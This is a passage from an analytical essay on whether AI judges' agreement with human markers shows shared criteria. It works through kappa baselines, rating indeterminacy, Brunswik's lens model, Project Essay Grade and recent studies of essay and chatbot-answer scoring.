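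$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{AI}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas for the three pairs of experts. Han and colleagues call a model "human-like" if $z$ is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if $z$ is above 1. They classify 23 models as human-like and four as super-consistent.

The boundary between the groups is unreliable because the standard deviation comes from only three numbers. One model counted as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, although GPT-4.5 counted as human-like with a higher kappa of 0.806, apparently because the human figures varied between models. No model would be super-consistent if the cut-off were 1.5 standard deviations instead of 1.

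The term "super-consistent" is slightly misleading, since the test measures a model's agreement with the experts, not whether it repeats its own verdicts. Han and colleagues suggest that super-consistent models may be more reliable than individual experts, or may oversimplify and miss legitimate differences of opinion. They say their benchmark can't show which is right.

Spearman's formula supports the first explanation, at least if the experts differ mostly by chance. A steady judge that shares their criteria should agree with an expert more than another expert does. The average kappa between experts was 0.80, so if kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, such a judge would score about 0.89. The best model reached only 0.813. A very steady model that agrees with experts only as much as they agree with each other is therefore more likely to have different criteria than one that agrees with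 them more.

Passing this test justifies using a model in place of one of the experts to check answers against a reference solution. It is weaker evidence that the model can replace an expert in judging essays, where no reference solution limits what a judge can reward.

### When several ratings are defensible

One person may also find more than one rating reasonable. A comment might be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, but the instructions force the rater to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, and recommend asking raters for a response set, meaning all the ratings they consider defensible.

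Forced choices lose information, and collecting more of them doesn't restore it. Suppose 50% of raters find a comment clearly toxic, 20% find it clearly harmless and 30% think either answer is defensible. If the undecided raters split evenly, 65% will choose "toxic", although 80% consider that answer defensible. A comment that 65% find clearly toxic and 35% find clearly harmless would produce the same result. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't work out from forced choices alone which answers raters consider defensible, unless the options cover every case, for instance by including "could be either".

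This can rank AI judges in the wrong order. Suppose people consider 30 of 100 comments ambiguous and choose "harmless" whenever they have to decide. One AI judge also finds these comments ambiguous but chooses "toxic", while another finds them clearly harmless. If both judges agree with people on the other 70, the first agrees with them on 70% of forced choices and the second on 100%. Yet the first judge matches people's actual views on every comment. It would also be the better choice for a website that wants to remove any comment that could reasonably be read as toxic.

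Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked second to last. When agreement was measured with response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

Guerdan and colleagues had to estimate the human response sets in these experiments because the existing data contained only forced choices. They varied the assumed rate at which a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, using a range taken from the AI models, which they had asked for both kinds of answer. The experiments therefore show that serious misranking is plausible, but not how often it happens with real raters. In their simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for just 100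 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

No More Marking's teachers also have to choose one of two pieces, even when either choice seems reasonable to them. A teacher and the AI may choose differently because the pair was close for both of them, in which case their disagreement isn't evidence that they use different criteria. They may also choose the same piece when the decision was obvious to the teacher but the AI nearly chose the other one. The company could learn more from the same number of decisions if it let teachers mark a pair as too close to call and reported how often the AI repeated its choice on those pairs.

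## Can judges who value different features still agree?

Judges who value different features can agree on most pairs if those features tend to occur in the same pieces of work. For example, pupils who argue well usually write fluently too, so a judge who mainly rewards argument and a judge who mainly rewards fluency will often choose the same essay.

### Two judges with opposite priorities

Suppose judge A gives argument a weight of 0.8 and fluency a weight of 0.2, and judge B does the reverse. If $x$ is the quality of an essay's argument and $y$ its fluency, their scores are

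$$S_A = 0.8x + 0.2y \qquad S_B = 0.2x + 0.8y$$

Both features follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.7, and neither judge makes slips. The variance of each judge's scores, and the covariance between the two sets of scores, are

$$\text{variance} = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 + 2(0.8)(0.2)(0.7) = 0.904$$

$$\text{covariance} = 2(0.8)(0.2) + (0.8^2 + 0.2^2)(0.7) = 0.796$$

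The correlation between the judges' scores is 0.796 / 0.904 = 0.88. They therefore agree on 1 − arccos(0.88)/π = 84% of random pairs. No More Marking's AI scale matches teachers' decisions about as often.

Most of the judges' agreement comes from pairs in which one essay is better on both features, because both judges always choose that essay. By the same formula, these make up 1 − arccos(0.7)/π = 74.7% of pairs. In the other 25.3%, one essay has the better argument and the other is more fluent. Only these conflicting pairs can reveal the judges' different priorities, and all the disagreements occur there. The judges disagree on 15.7% of all pairs, so they agree on (25.3 − 15.7) / 25.3 = 38% of the conflicting ones, less than the 50% expected if each chose at random.

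When one essay is better on argument and the other on fluency, judges A and B agree only if the essays differ more than four times as much on one feature as on the other. If one essay is one standard deviation better on argument and 0.1 worse on fluency, A prefers it by 0.78 points and B by 0.12. If it is 0.5 worse on fluency, A still prefers it by 0.70, but B prefers the other essay by 0.20.

The next table keeps both judges exactly as they are and changes only the correlation between argument and fluency.

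| Correlation between features | Conflicting pairs | Agreement on conflicting pairs | Agreement on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 60% | 27% | 56% |
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 34% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 36% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 38% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 39% | 91% |

Agreement on all pairs rises from 56% to 91%, mostly because conflicting pairs become rarer. The features can also be negatively correlated, for instance in a timed exam where pupils who plan their argument carefully have less time to polish their sentences.

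The judges disagree widely about some pupils. A thoughtful pupil who is still learning English might write an essay that is one standard deviation above average on argument and one below on fluency. Judge A would place it at the 74th percentile and judge B at the 26th. If argument and fluency have a correlation of 0.7, argument is at least two standard deviations ahead of fluency in only about one essay in 200. These essays have almost no effect on the agreement rate, but in an assessment of 70,000 pupils they would come from about 340.

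### The lens model

Psychologists have studied this kind of agreement using the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed from an idea of Fritz Heider's. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues explain in *Brunswik’s Lens Model* (2025) that people often cannot observe what they want to judge, so they infer it from imperfect cues, much as they might see an object through a lens. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the model to ten clinical psychologists, who estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four aspects of the patients' responses to an inkblot test. The psychologists' estimates had a median correlation of 0.47 with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test.

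Hursch, Hammond and Hursch turned the model into an equation in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker reformulated it in the same year. School writing has no equivalent of the IQ test to check verdicts against, but the equation also works for comparing two judges. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, give this version:

$$r_A = G R_1 R_2 + C\sqrt{1-R_1^2}\sqrt{1-R_2^2}$$

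To use it, a researcher measures some features of each piece and finds the weighted sum of them that best predicts each judge's scores.

- $r_A$ is the correlation between the two judges' scores.
- $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the correlations between each judge's scores and the weighted sum for that judge. They fall if a judge is inconsistent or responds to something the researcher did not measure.
- $G$, the matching term, is the correlation between the two weighted sums.
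- $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the judges' scores that the weighted sums fail to predict.

Judges A and B follow their formulas perfectly, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ are 1, the second term of the equation is 0, and $G$ is 0.88. $G$ compares the scores that two sets of weights produce on a particular set of essays, so it can be high even if the weights are very different. Dhami and Olsson describe $G$ as a measure of how similar two judges' policies are, which is misleading here because A and B have opposite priorities.

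Of the covariance of 0.796, only 0.320 comes from the weights that both judges give to the same feature. The other 0.476 arises because A's preferred feature tends to accompany B's, so they can agree while preferring different features. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) remark in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* that $G$ is typically high. A high $G$ is much weaker evidence of shared criteria than it seems.

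The equation also shows why judges with identical criteria may agree less than judges with different ones. If two judges use the same weights but each has an $R$ of 0.9 because of random slips, their scores correlate at 0.81 and they agree on 80% of random pairs. A and B, who are perfectly consistent, agree on 84%. Dhami and Olsson call it "false disagreement" when judges disagree in practice but not in principle, and "false agreement" when the reverse happens. They attribute both to inconsistency, but correlated features can produce false agreement without any inconsistency.

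Real judges can be much less consistent than this. Doherty and colleagues describe a study of 16 insurance managers who assessed job applicants from 66 pieces of information. Their values of $R$ ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If two managers both had an $R$ of 0.45, their judgments would have a correlation of only 0.20 even with identical weights, unless they also responded similarly to something outside the formula.

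$C$ captures such shared responses. Suppose a teacher's scores and an AI judge's scores correlate at 0.80, but a researcher has measured only length and spelling. If both values of $R$ are 0.70 and $G$ is 0.95, the first half of the equation accounts for 0.47 of the 0.80. $C$ must then be about 0.66, so both judges are responding to something the researcher has not measured, perhaps the quality of the ideas. Doherty and colleagues drop the second half of the equation, which contains $C$, because it is usually small. It could be large for essays, where many important features are hard to count.

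Laboratory experiments support the view that correlated features increase agreement. In the standard design, researchers train two people to rely on different cues and then ask them to make joint judgements. Dhami and Olsson report that, in research by Berndt Brehmer, people agreed more when the cues were correlated, even though they did less to reduce the differences between their policies (how they used the cues to make judgements). Mumpower and Hammond suggested that people had little reason to change their original policies because those policies already allowed accurate judgements.

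Researchers can avoid the problem by combining features at random. Doherty and colleagues describe a re-enactment in which negotiators from both sides took part after a three-month strike at Dow Chemical in 1971. Four issues, such as the wage increase and the number of strikers to be recalled, each had five possible levels, giving 625 possible contracts. The negotiators rated 25 of these, selected at random. In real contracts, a concession on one issue might regularly accompany a concession on another. The random selection removed any such pattern, which made it easier to see how much each negotiator cared about each issue.

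### Why very different weights give similar rankings

Judges who weight features differently can still agree substantially, even when the features are uncorrelated. Dawes (1979) points out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80 when $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated. Two judges who used these formulas would agree on which item is better in 80% of random pairs, although one gives $Y$ twice the weight of $X$ and the other does the reverse.

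Dawes also describes an experiment he ran with Bernard Corrigan on five prediction tasks, such as predicting students' grades from ten measures of ability and personality. For each task they built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each feature counted for or against. They compared these with formulas fitted to human judges' predictions. The random formulas had an average correlation of 0.51 with the grades of students at Illinois, against 0.50 for the formulas based on judges there. For psychiatric diagnosis the figures were 0.30 and 0.31. The formulas based on judges did better in one task, assigning values to ellipses, at 0.89 against 0.84.

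Dawes's explanation is that prediction has a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones produce almost the same output. If random weights predict grades as well as a judge's weights do, we can infer very little about a judge's weights from the accuracy of their predictions. Equal accuracy is less direct evidence about agreement, because two formulas can predict an outcome equally well and still rank people differently, particularly if neither predicts it very well.

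Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, worked out how much accuracy is lost when equal weights replace the best ones. He assumed $k$ independent features whose best weights were spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and gave each a weight of 0.5. He calculated the expected loss as $k/96$ of the variance in the outcome. This seems too low by a factor of two, since the average squared error over that range is 0.5²/12, or 1/48. For three features, the loss would be about 6% of the variance instead of 3%, which is still modest.

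With more features, the weights can matter even less. Two judges might each consider ten features and choose every weight at random between 0 and 1. If the features are independent, the judges' scores will have a correlation of roughly 0.75 and they will agree on about 77% of pairs. If any two features have a correlation of 0.5, these figures rise to 0.94 and 89%. The judges then agree more often than No More Marking's teachers do, even though they chose their weights independently. Wainer cites a 1938 theorem by Samuel Wilks which shows that, with enough correlated features, almost any combination of them gives the same predictions.

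Wainer's result requires that all the features point in the same direction and correlate positively with each other. It therefore doesn't cover a judge who counts long words as a fault, or features that trade off against each other. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, adds that earlier demonstrations used idealised sets of features, which left it unclear what happens when the relationships between features are more complicated. Those relationships are probably more complicated in essays, so the 89% figure is an illustration, not an estimate for real writing.

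### Project Essay Grade

Project Essay Grade, the first computer program to mark essays, is a real example. Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut began the project in 1964. His 1967 paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, distinguishes the prediction of human marks from the qualities that people care about. Page called an intrinsic quality, such as apt word choice, a "trin". He called anything the computer could measure to approximate it, such as the proportion of uncommon words, a "prox".

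In the first trial, at least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils at an American high school. The program measured 30 proxies in each essay, including the number of commas, prepositions and spelling errors and the average length of words. Page then used regression to find the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgements. The predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' judgements.

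Page also tested the program on 138 essays by pupils whose work had not been used to set the weights. The correlations among four teachers and the computer ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 65–71% of random pairs of essays. He presented the results under the heading "Which one is the computer?" and concluded that, for practical purposes, the five judges were "indistinguishable from one another". Developers of AI judges make essentially the same comparison today.

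Critics expected the program to fail on creativity, so Page asked 32 English teachers to rate 256 essays on five separate qualities, with eight teachers rating each essay. He tried to predict each quality from the same 30 counts. After adjusting for the number of proxes and for the unreliability of the teachers' ratings, he obtained these correlations:

| Quality | Reliability of eight teachers' combined ratings | Corrected correlation with the program |
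|---|---|---|
| Ideas or content | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Organisation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Style | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Mechanics | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Creativity | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The program predicted creativity better than mechanics, although it counted spelling errors and punctuation and had no measure of originality. The most likely reason is that pupils teachers considered creative also tended to use longer and more varied words. Page acknowledged that the program largely ignored word order. An essay with its paragraphs shuffled would therefore have received almost the same mark, and a pupil who knew what the program counted could have exploited it.

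Project Essay Grade shows that judges with different criteria can agree about as often as judges with the same ones. However, the teachers agreed only modestly with each other, so the program had an easy standard to meet. Page had also chosen the program's weights to predict teachers' judgements.

His data also show that a feature can correlate strongly with marks but have little weight. The number of common words had a correlation of −0.48 with the teachers' judgements, one of the strongest in the study. Its weight in the formula with all 30 proxes was only −0.07, because other measures, such as word length, carried much of the same information.

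Page was still defending the approach in 1995, when Education Week reported on a later version of the program, which learned from 1,014 essays. He said that the goal was to measure the trins but that "the 'proxes' do a good job". He had good evidence that the program could predict human marks, but agreement is weaker evidence of what a score means. Chung and Baker wrote in a 2003 book chapter on automated scoring that a close match with human markers is welcome but not necessarily convincing evidence of validity. They also noted that researchers had done little to find out whether programs trained on human marks reproduced human biases.

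### What agreement rules out

Defenders of the inference can reply that agreement excludes many possibilities, even though it doesn't identify a judge's exact weights. An AI judge that chose essays only by something unrelated to quality would agree with teachers only half the time. Agreement was also higher in the school trials than in Page's. After correction for unreliability, No More Marking's AI scale correlated at least 0.93 with the teachers' consensus, compared with 0.64–0.78 for Page's program on the five qualities. The essays were different, but it would be surprising if 30 simple counts could match the AI scale's correlation.

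The reply is even stronger if the sample contains many combinations of features. Suppose a judge who gives weight only to argument and fluency must agree with judge A on at least 83% of random pairs to pass. If the two features have a correlation of 0.7, any such judge who puts at least about 15% of the weight on argument will pass, and even one who ignores argument will agree with A on 79% of pairs. If the features are uncorrelated, the judge must put about half the weight on argument to pass, and one who ignores it will agree on only 58%. Including essays that are fluent but empty, or clumsy but well argued, therefore rules out many rival sets of weights.

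Neither a large sample nor a wide range of quality guarantees this kind of variety. Mixing age groups can even make a difference in judges' priorities harder to detect, because older pupils tend to be better at everything. Suppose argument and fluency have a correlation of 0.3 within a year group, and improvement with age adds as much variation to each feature as there is within a single year. The correlation in the combined sample rises to 0.65, and agreement between A and B rises from 74% to 83%.

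Testing an AI judge on several kinds of work is more useful if features are related differently in each kind. Judges A and B would agree often on essays where argument and fluency usually go together, but only 66% of the time where they are unrelated. An AI judge that stays close to the human baseline on both kinds of essay is unlikely to have B's priorities. No More Marking's agreement rate was 81–83% for its large writing assessments and 77% for history essays. The lower rate could reflect different criteria, but without a human baseline for the same history essays, it could equally mean that teachers find them harder to judge.

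It is reasonable to ignore differences in judges' weights that rarely change a verdict when comparing the average scores of large schools. It is less safe to do so for individual pupils with uneven strengths, or for future work in which the features no longer occur together.

### When agreement is strong evidence

To update the odds that judges share criteria, Bayes' rule says to multiply them by the likelihood ratio of the observed result. This ratio is the probability of the result if the criteria are the same, divided by its probability if they differ. If the ratio is close to 1, the result is weak evidence, however high the agreement rate, and a ratio below 1 favours different criteria.

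Suppose all the teachers have judge A's weights but make random slips, while an AI judge makes no slips and has either A's or B's weights. The AI agrees with teachers on 83 of 100 random pairs, and the human baseline is 85%. The table shows how this result changes the odds that the AI has A's weights rather than B's. It covers both possible meanings of the baseline because No More Marking has not explained how it calculated its own baseline.

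| Correlation between features | What the 85% baseline compares | Expected agreement with A's weights | Expected agreement with B's weights | Effect of 83 out of 100 on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Two teachers | 89% | 81% | 5 to 1 for B |
| 0.7 | A teacher and a near-perfect scale | 85% | 79% | 1.5 to 1 for A |
| 0 | Two teachers | 89% | 65% | Over 600 to 1 for A |
| 0 | A teacher and a near-perfect scale | 85% | 64% | About 7,000 to 1 for A |

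The same agreement rate is moderate evidence against shared criteria in the first row, negligible evidence in the second and overwhelming evidence for them in the last two. In the first row, an AI judge with the teachers' weights should beat the baseline because it makes no slips, so a result just below the baseline is evidence that its weights differ. Collecting more decisions would not resolve the uncertainty, because random variation is already tiny with 133,983 decisions. The conclusion depends almost entirely on how the company calculated the baseline and how closely the features are correlated in children's writing.

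The answer also depends on which alternatives are plausible. The school trials should do much more to persuade someone who first suspected that the AI only counted words than someone who suspected that it weighted features slightly differently from human markers. On some collections of essays, however, scores based on length alone agree with human markers nearly as well as the markers agree with each other.

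Researchers can learn more from the same verdicts by reporting agreement on conflicting pairs separately. In the first row of the table, the AI judge's expected agreement with teachers is 89% with A's weights and 81% with B's, but on conflicting pairs alone it is 76% and 44%. If the features have a correlation of 0.7 and teachers see random pairs, about 34,000 of the 133,983 decisions would be on conflicting pairs. To find them, the company would have to measure each piece's features, as Page did with his punched cards.

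## Which features do human and AI verdicts track?

To look for differences in criteria, researchers can predict verdicts from measured features, as in the lens model. They fit one regression to the human marks and another to the AI marks:

$$\text{mark} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + \text{remainder}$$

Each $x$ is a measured feature. Its coefficient $b$ is the expected difference in marks between two pieces that differ by one unit on that feature and are equal on the other measured features. Similar coefficients for both judges suggest that they weight the features similarly. Researchers also report $R^2$, the share of the variation in marks that the features predict.

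The coefficients are hard to compare because they depend on how widely a judge spreads its marks as well as on what the judge values. An AI judge that gives nearly everyone a middling mark will have smaller coefficients than a person with the same priorities. Dividing each coefficient by the spread of the judge's marks corrects for this, but random error widens the spread of human marks, so the division understates how much every feature matters to people.

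### University psychology assignments

In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues applied the method to 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. Their project, OpRaise, compared the official marks with marks given by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose instructions for each model and tested the models on the other 608.

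A weighted average of the three models' marks agreed with the human marks at a QWK of 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.34 at Manchester Metropolitan. Each assignment had only one official mark, so Corsi and colleagues could not calculate a baseline for agreement between human markers. Earlier studies of similar work found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between two markers. GPT-5.4's rank correlation of 0.67 with the Cambridge marks is within that range, so someone using the argument from agreement would conclude that it broadly shares the Cambridge markers' criteria.

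Corsi and colleagues then measured 33 features of each assignment and combined them into six components, because many of the features overlapped. Three of the components reliably predicted the AI marks:

| | Human marks | Average AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for length and density of information | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Coefficient for range of vocabulary | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Coefficient for sentence complexity and readability | 0.01 | 0.34 |
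| Variation predicted by all six components and the university | 11% | 39% |

In the project's regression, length and vocabulary predicted both the human and the AI marks, and greater length went with a slightly larger rise in the human marks. Sentence complexity predicted only the AI marks, but the human coefficient is so uncertain (95% interval about −0.32 to 0.34) that it could be as large as the AI's. These results only partly support the University of Cambridge's summary of the project, which calls the AI marks "oversensitive" to language and the links between language and human marks "broadly negligible".

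The features predicted 39% of the variation in AI marks but only 11% in human marks. However, the AI marks also varied much less. Assignments that humans marked ten marks apart differed by only about three AI marks on average. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the features and the university account for a standard deviation of about 3.5 marks in both the human and the AI marks, while everything else accounts for nearly 10 in the human marks and between 4 and 5 in the AI marks. The AI marks are therefore more predictable mainly because they contain less variation from other sources.

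That large remainder in the human marks could reflect judgement of ideas and knowledge of psychology, which word counts can't measure, or inconsistency between markers. Corsi and colleagues lean towards judgement. Inconsistency probably explains some of it too, but not the whole gap in predictability between human and AI marks. Even if the human marks had a reliability of 0.47, the bottom of the published range, the features would predict about 24% of the variation in the markers' consensus, compared with 32–37% for the individual AI models.

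The AI models also had little information about the markers' criteria. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions of the instructions and kept the most accurate one for each model. Those for Claude and Gemini contained no mark scheme, and GPT-5.4's had only a short summary of the grade boundaries. Adding the full mark scheme did not make any of the models more accurate, and it made Gemini clearly worse.

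High agreement did not mean similar use of features. The AI marks correlated more strongly than the human marks with 27 of the 33 features at Cambridge, where agreement was highest, but with only 14 at Nottingham, where agreement was lower. The samples were small (106 assignments at Cambridge and 138 at Nottingham), but the comparison is a direct reason not to infer similar criteria from a high agreement rate.

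### School essays and the length baseline

By contrast, Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found that essay length correlated more strongly with human scores than with AI scores. They used 1,000 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10 (roughly ages 11 to 16), which human raters had scored from 1 to 6, and had 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, score the same essays. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.73 for the human raters. For the models, the median was 0.42 and none exceeded 0.51.

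The median model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points higher than people did and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models which give length less weight may be closer to the mark scheme, because human raters seem to rely on length.

They also tested how well length alone could reproduce the human scores. They took 100 essays with human scores, found the word counts that best separated each score from the next, and applied these cut-offs to the remaining essays. They adjusted the AI scores the same way for comparison.

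| Basis for the score | QWK with human scores |
|---|---|
| Best single open-weight model | 0.538 |
| Average of the three best open-weight models | 0.621 |
| Essay length alone | 0.688 |
| Three best open-weight models plus length | 0.758 |
| Another human rater (published figure for the full dataset) | 0.745 |

Word counts agreed with the human scores more closely than any of the 18 models did, and nearly as closely as a second human did. An AI judge with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.70 on these essays would look almost as good as a human rater, but that agreement wouldn't show that it valued anything beyond length.

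No More Marking has not published a baseline of this kind. A rank correlation of 0.73 means that always choosing the longer essay in a pair would match the order of the human scores about 77% of the time. The company's AI scale matched teachers' choices in 83% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the American essays may differ from the company's in how closely length follows quality. Even among the American essays, the relationship varied by topic. When Rangel and Davalos set the cut-off points on six topics and applied them to the seventh, the QWK ranged from 0.49 to 0.77.

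Stronger models may do better. Rangel and Davalos also had four proprietary models score 50 of the essays, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, reached a QWK of 0.748. This matches the human baseline, but the 95% interval runs from 0.588 to 0.853, so the model's agreement could be clearly lower than a word count's or clearly higher than a second human rater's. The length correlations cover only the 18 open-weight models, so they don't show whether Claude's scores follow length as closely as human scores do.

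It is also doubtful that the open-weight models discounted length specifically. Their scores had a median correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, which had a correlation of 0.73 with length. If an AI score were simply the human score plus deviations unrelated to length, its correlation with length would be 0.53 × 0.73, or 0.39. The observed median was 0.42. The models therefore seem to have disagreed with the human scores in general, which would by itself account for roughly this weaker correlation with length. They may have disagreed because they received the mark scheme and the essay but not the source texts that the pupils had been writing about.

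### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

AI marks followed the measured features more closely than human marks did in the university study, and less closely in the school study. The contrast is smaller for the number of points that length is worth, because human marks rose more steeply with length in both studies. Between the shortest and longest fifths of the school essays, the average human score rose by 2.2 points and the median model's by about 0.9. The studies diverge only when the rise in each judge's marks is compared with how much that judge's marks vary overall.

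The most likely explanation is that one group marked more consistently than the other, since random error and individual opinion both weaken the correlation with every feature. Two human raters of the school essays had a QWK of 0.745, while two of the open-weight models typically had 0.529. In the university study, every pair of AI models had a QWK above 0.74, while pairs of human markers on similar work have had correlations as low as 0.47. In each study, the group whose marks followed the features more closely probably also had more agreement among its members.

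Length also means something different in the two settings. The school essays had a median of 345 words, and some pupils wrote very little, so a low word count may be a sign that a pupil ran out of time or ideas. University coursework usually has a word limit. The university sample also covered 87 assignments, and the regression adjusted for the university but not for the assignment. Some of the apparent effect of length could therefore come from comparing long reports with short exam essays.

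In a third setting, people and AI hardly differed. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French exam essays, found that AI scores correlated more strongly with linguistic features than individual human ratings did, but only by about 0.02 on average. This is less surprising in a language exam, where vocabulary and sentence structure are close to what the examiners want to measure. Together, the three studies don't support a general claim that AI judges rely on surface features either more or less than people do.

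### Agreement among AI judges

If AI judges agree with each other more than with people, they may share criteria that people don't use. Corsi and colleagues found that all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging the models therefore did little to correct these errors. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with human markers.

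Some of these shared errors may be the human marker's. If a marker gives an assignment ten marks too few, three accurate AI judges will all appear too generous. But marker error could explain all of the shared deviations only if the official marks had a reliability of about 0.3, which is below the published range. The models therefore probably share some preferences that the markers lack.

Agreement among the models in the school study was much lower. The median QWK between two open-weight models was 0.529, only slightly above the median of 0.481 between a model and the human scores. Models that agreed more with the human scores also agreed more with other models (a rank correlation of 0.93).

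If AI judges agree with each other only because they are consistent, their agreement is weak evidence that they use different criteria from people. It is stronger evidence if people agree with each other more than with the AI, because a consistent AI judge with the same criteria should agree with a person more closely than another person does. Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, found this pattern in 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in their second language. Human experts nearly always agreed more with each other than with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3, and the models agreed with each other even more than the experts did. These models are old now, and part of the gap could arise because they grade more harshly or leniently than the experts.

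### Modelling the gap between human and AI verdicts

Instead of fitting separate regressions, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the difference between the two judges directly. Their model, Bridge, assumes that people have an underlying score $Z^h$ for each chatbot answer and that the AI judge's underlying score is

$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma_1x_1 + \gamma_2x_2 + \dots$$

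Here $\beta$ rescales the human score, and each $\gamma$ is how much more or less credit the AI gives a feature than people do. If every $\gamma$ is zero, the AI and people rank answers identically. Neither underlying score can be observed, so Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the AI's score from the probabilities it assigns to each possible verdict. They then estimate $\beta$ and the $\gamma$s by using that score and the measured features to predict the human verdicts.

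Maia Polo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to six AI judges' scores for two sets of chatbot answers. On both sets, all six judges gave longer answers lower scores than shorter answers that people had rated equally. One set came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. On that set, for a given human score, all six also scored creative and engaging answers lower and answers with bold text higher. The researchers conclude that AI judges favour brevity more than people do, and that people reward creativity more. These differences were not statistically significant for technical questions alone, though that sample was smaller.

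The negative coefficients are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model assumes that the human score and the measured features fully determine the AI's score. Suppose people score answers as length plus accuracy, two unrelated features with equal variance. An AI judge uses the same formula but adds a quirk that has the same variance and is unrelated to either feature. If researchers measure only length, a linear version of Bridge will estimate $\beta$ as 2 and $\gamma$ for length as −1. The AI would appear to undervalue length, although it gives length the same weight that people do. The quirk makes the AI's score a worse guide to human opinion, so length helps to predict the human score, and the model treats this as a penalty by the AI on length.

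The same thing could happen with any feature people like, including creativity. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that omitted features can distort their estimates, and they describe the coefficients as associations, not causal effects.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), by contrast, found that people comparing answers on an academic forum tended to prefer shorter and more informal ones, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal ones. GPT-5.1 also preferred answers by OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Whether people prefer brevity or detail seems to depend heavily on who is reading and why, so a difference found on one website may not hold on another.

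### Reports on data analysis

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied longer pieces of work. Users of the platform upload data and a question, receive reports from two AI models, and choose the better one without knowing which model wrote it. Three AI judges also compared 500 of these pairs, and each agreed with the users on 66–67% of them. There is no rate of agreement between people to compare this with, because only the person who asked the question voted on each pair.

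The AI judges and the users differed in how often they chose the report that had more of a feature:

| Feature of the report | Users chose it | AI judges chose it (average) |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More use of tools, such as running code | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More files produced | 64.9% | 71.7% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that users favour visually rich reports and AI judges favour signs of thorough analysis. However, the 500 pairs seem unrepresentative of the platform's 2,038 votes. Across all the votes, users chose the report with more pages only 50.4% of the time and the one with more figures 57.2% of the time. Users and AI judges differ most on these two features, so the gaps between them might be much smaller on the platform as a whole.

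The sample also included 37 pairs in which one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, while the AI judges chose it in 68–78%. However, the AI judges also decided which report was more correct, so a user who disagreed with them about correctness would appear to care more about figures.

### Same perceptions, different weights

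Judges may disagree because they perceive the work differently or because they give different weight to what they perceive. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by having 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and accuracy.

When two small models with a strong position bias are excluded, judges who preferred different answers overall still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges who preferred the same answer. Cao and colleagues call this a "hidden consensus", but they counted an attribute only if both judges gave a definite verdict that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. For judges who disagreed overall, only about 22% of comparisons met that condition. When Cao and colleagues counted the lack of a clear verdict as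 a third possible answer, kappa was lower for attributes (0.43) than for overall choices (0.49). Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. For example, judges who disagreed overall agreed only 64% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate.

The evidence that the judges used different weights is stronger. Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's overall choices from its attribute verdicts:

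$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1d_1 + w_2d_2 + \dots)}}$$

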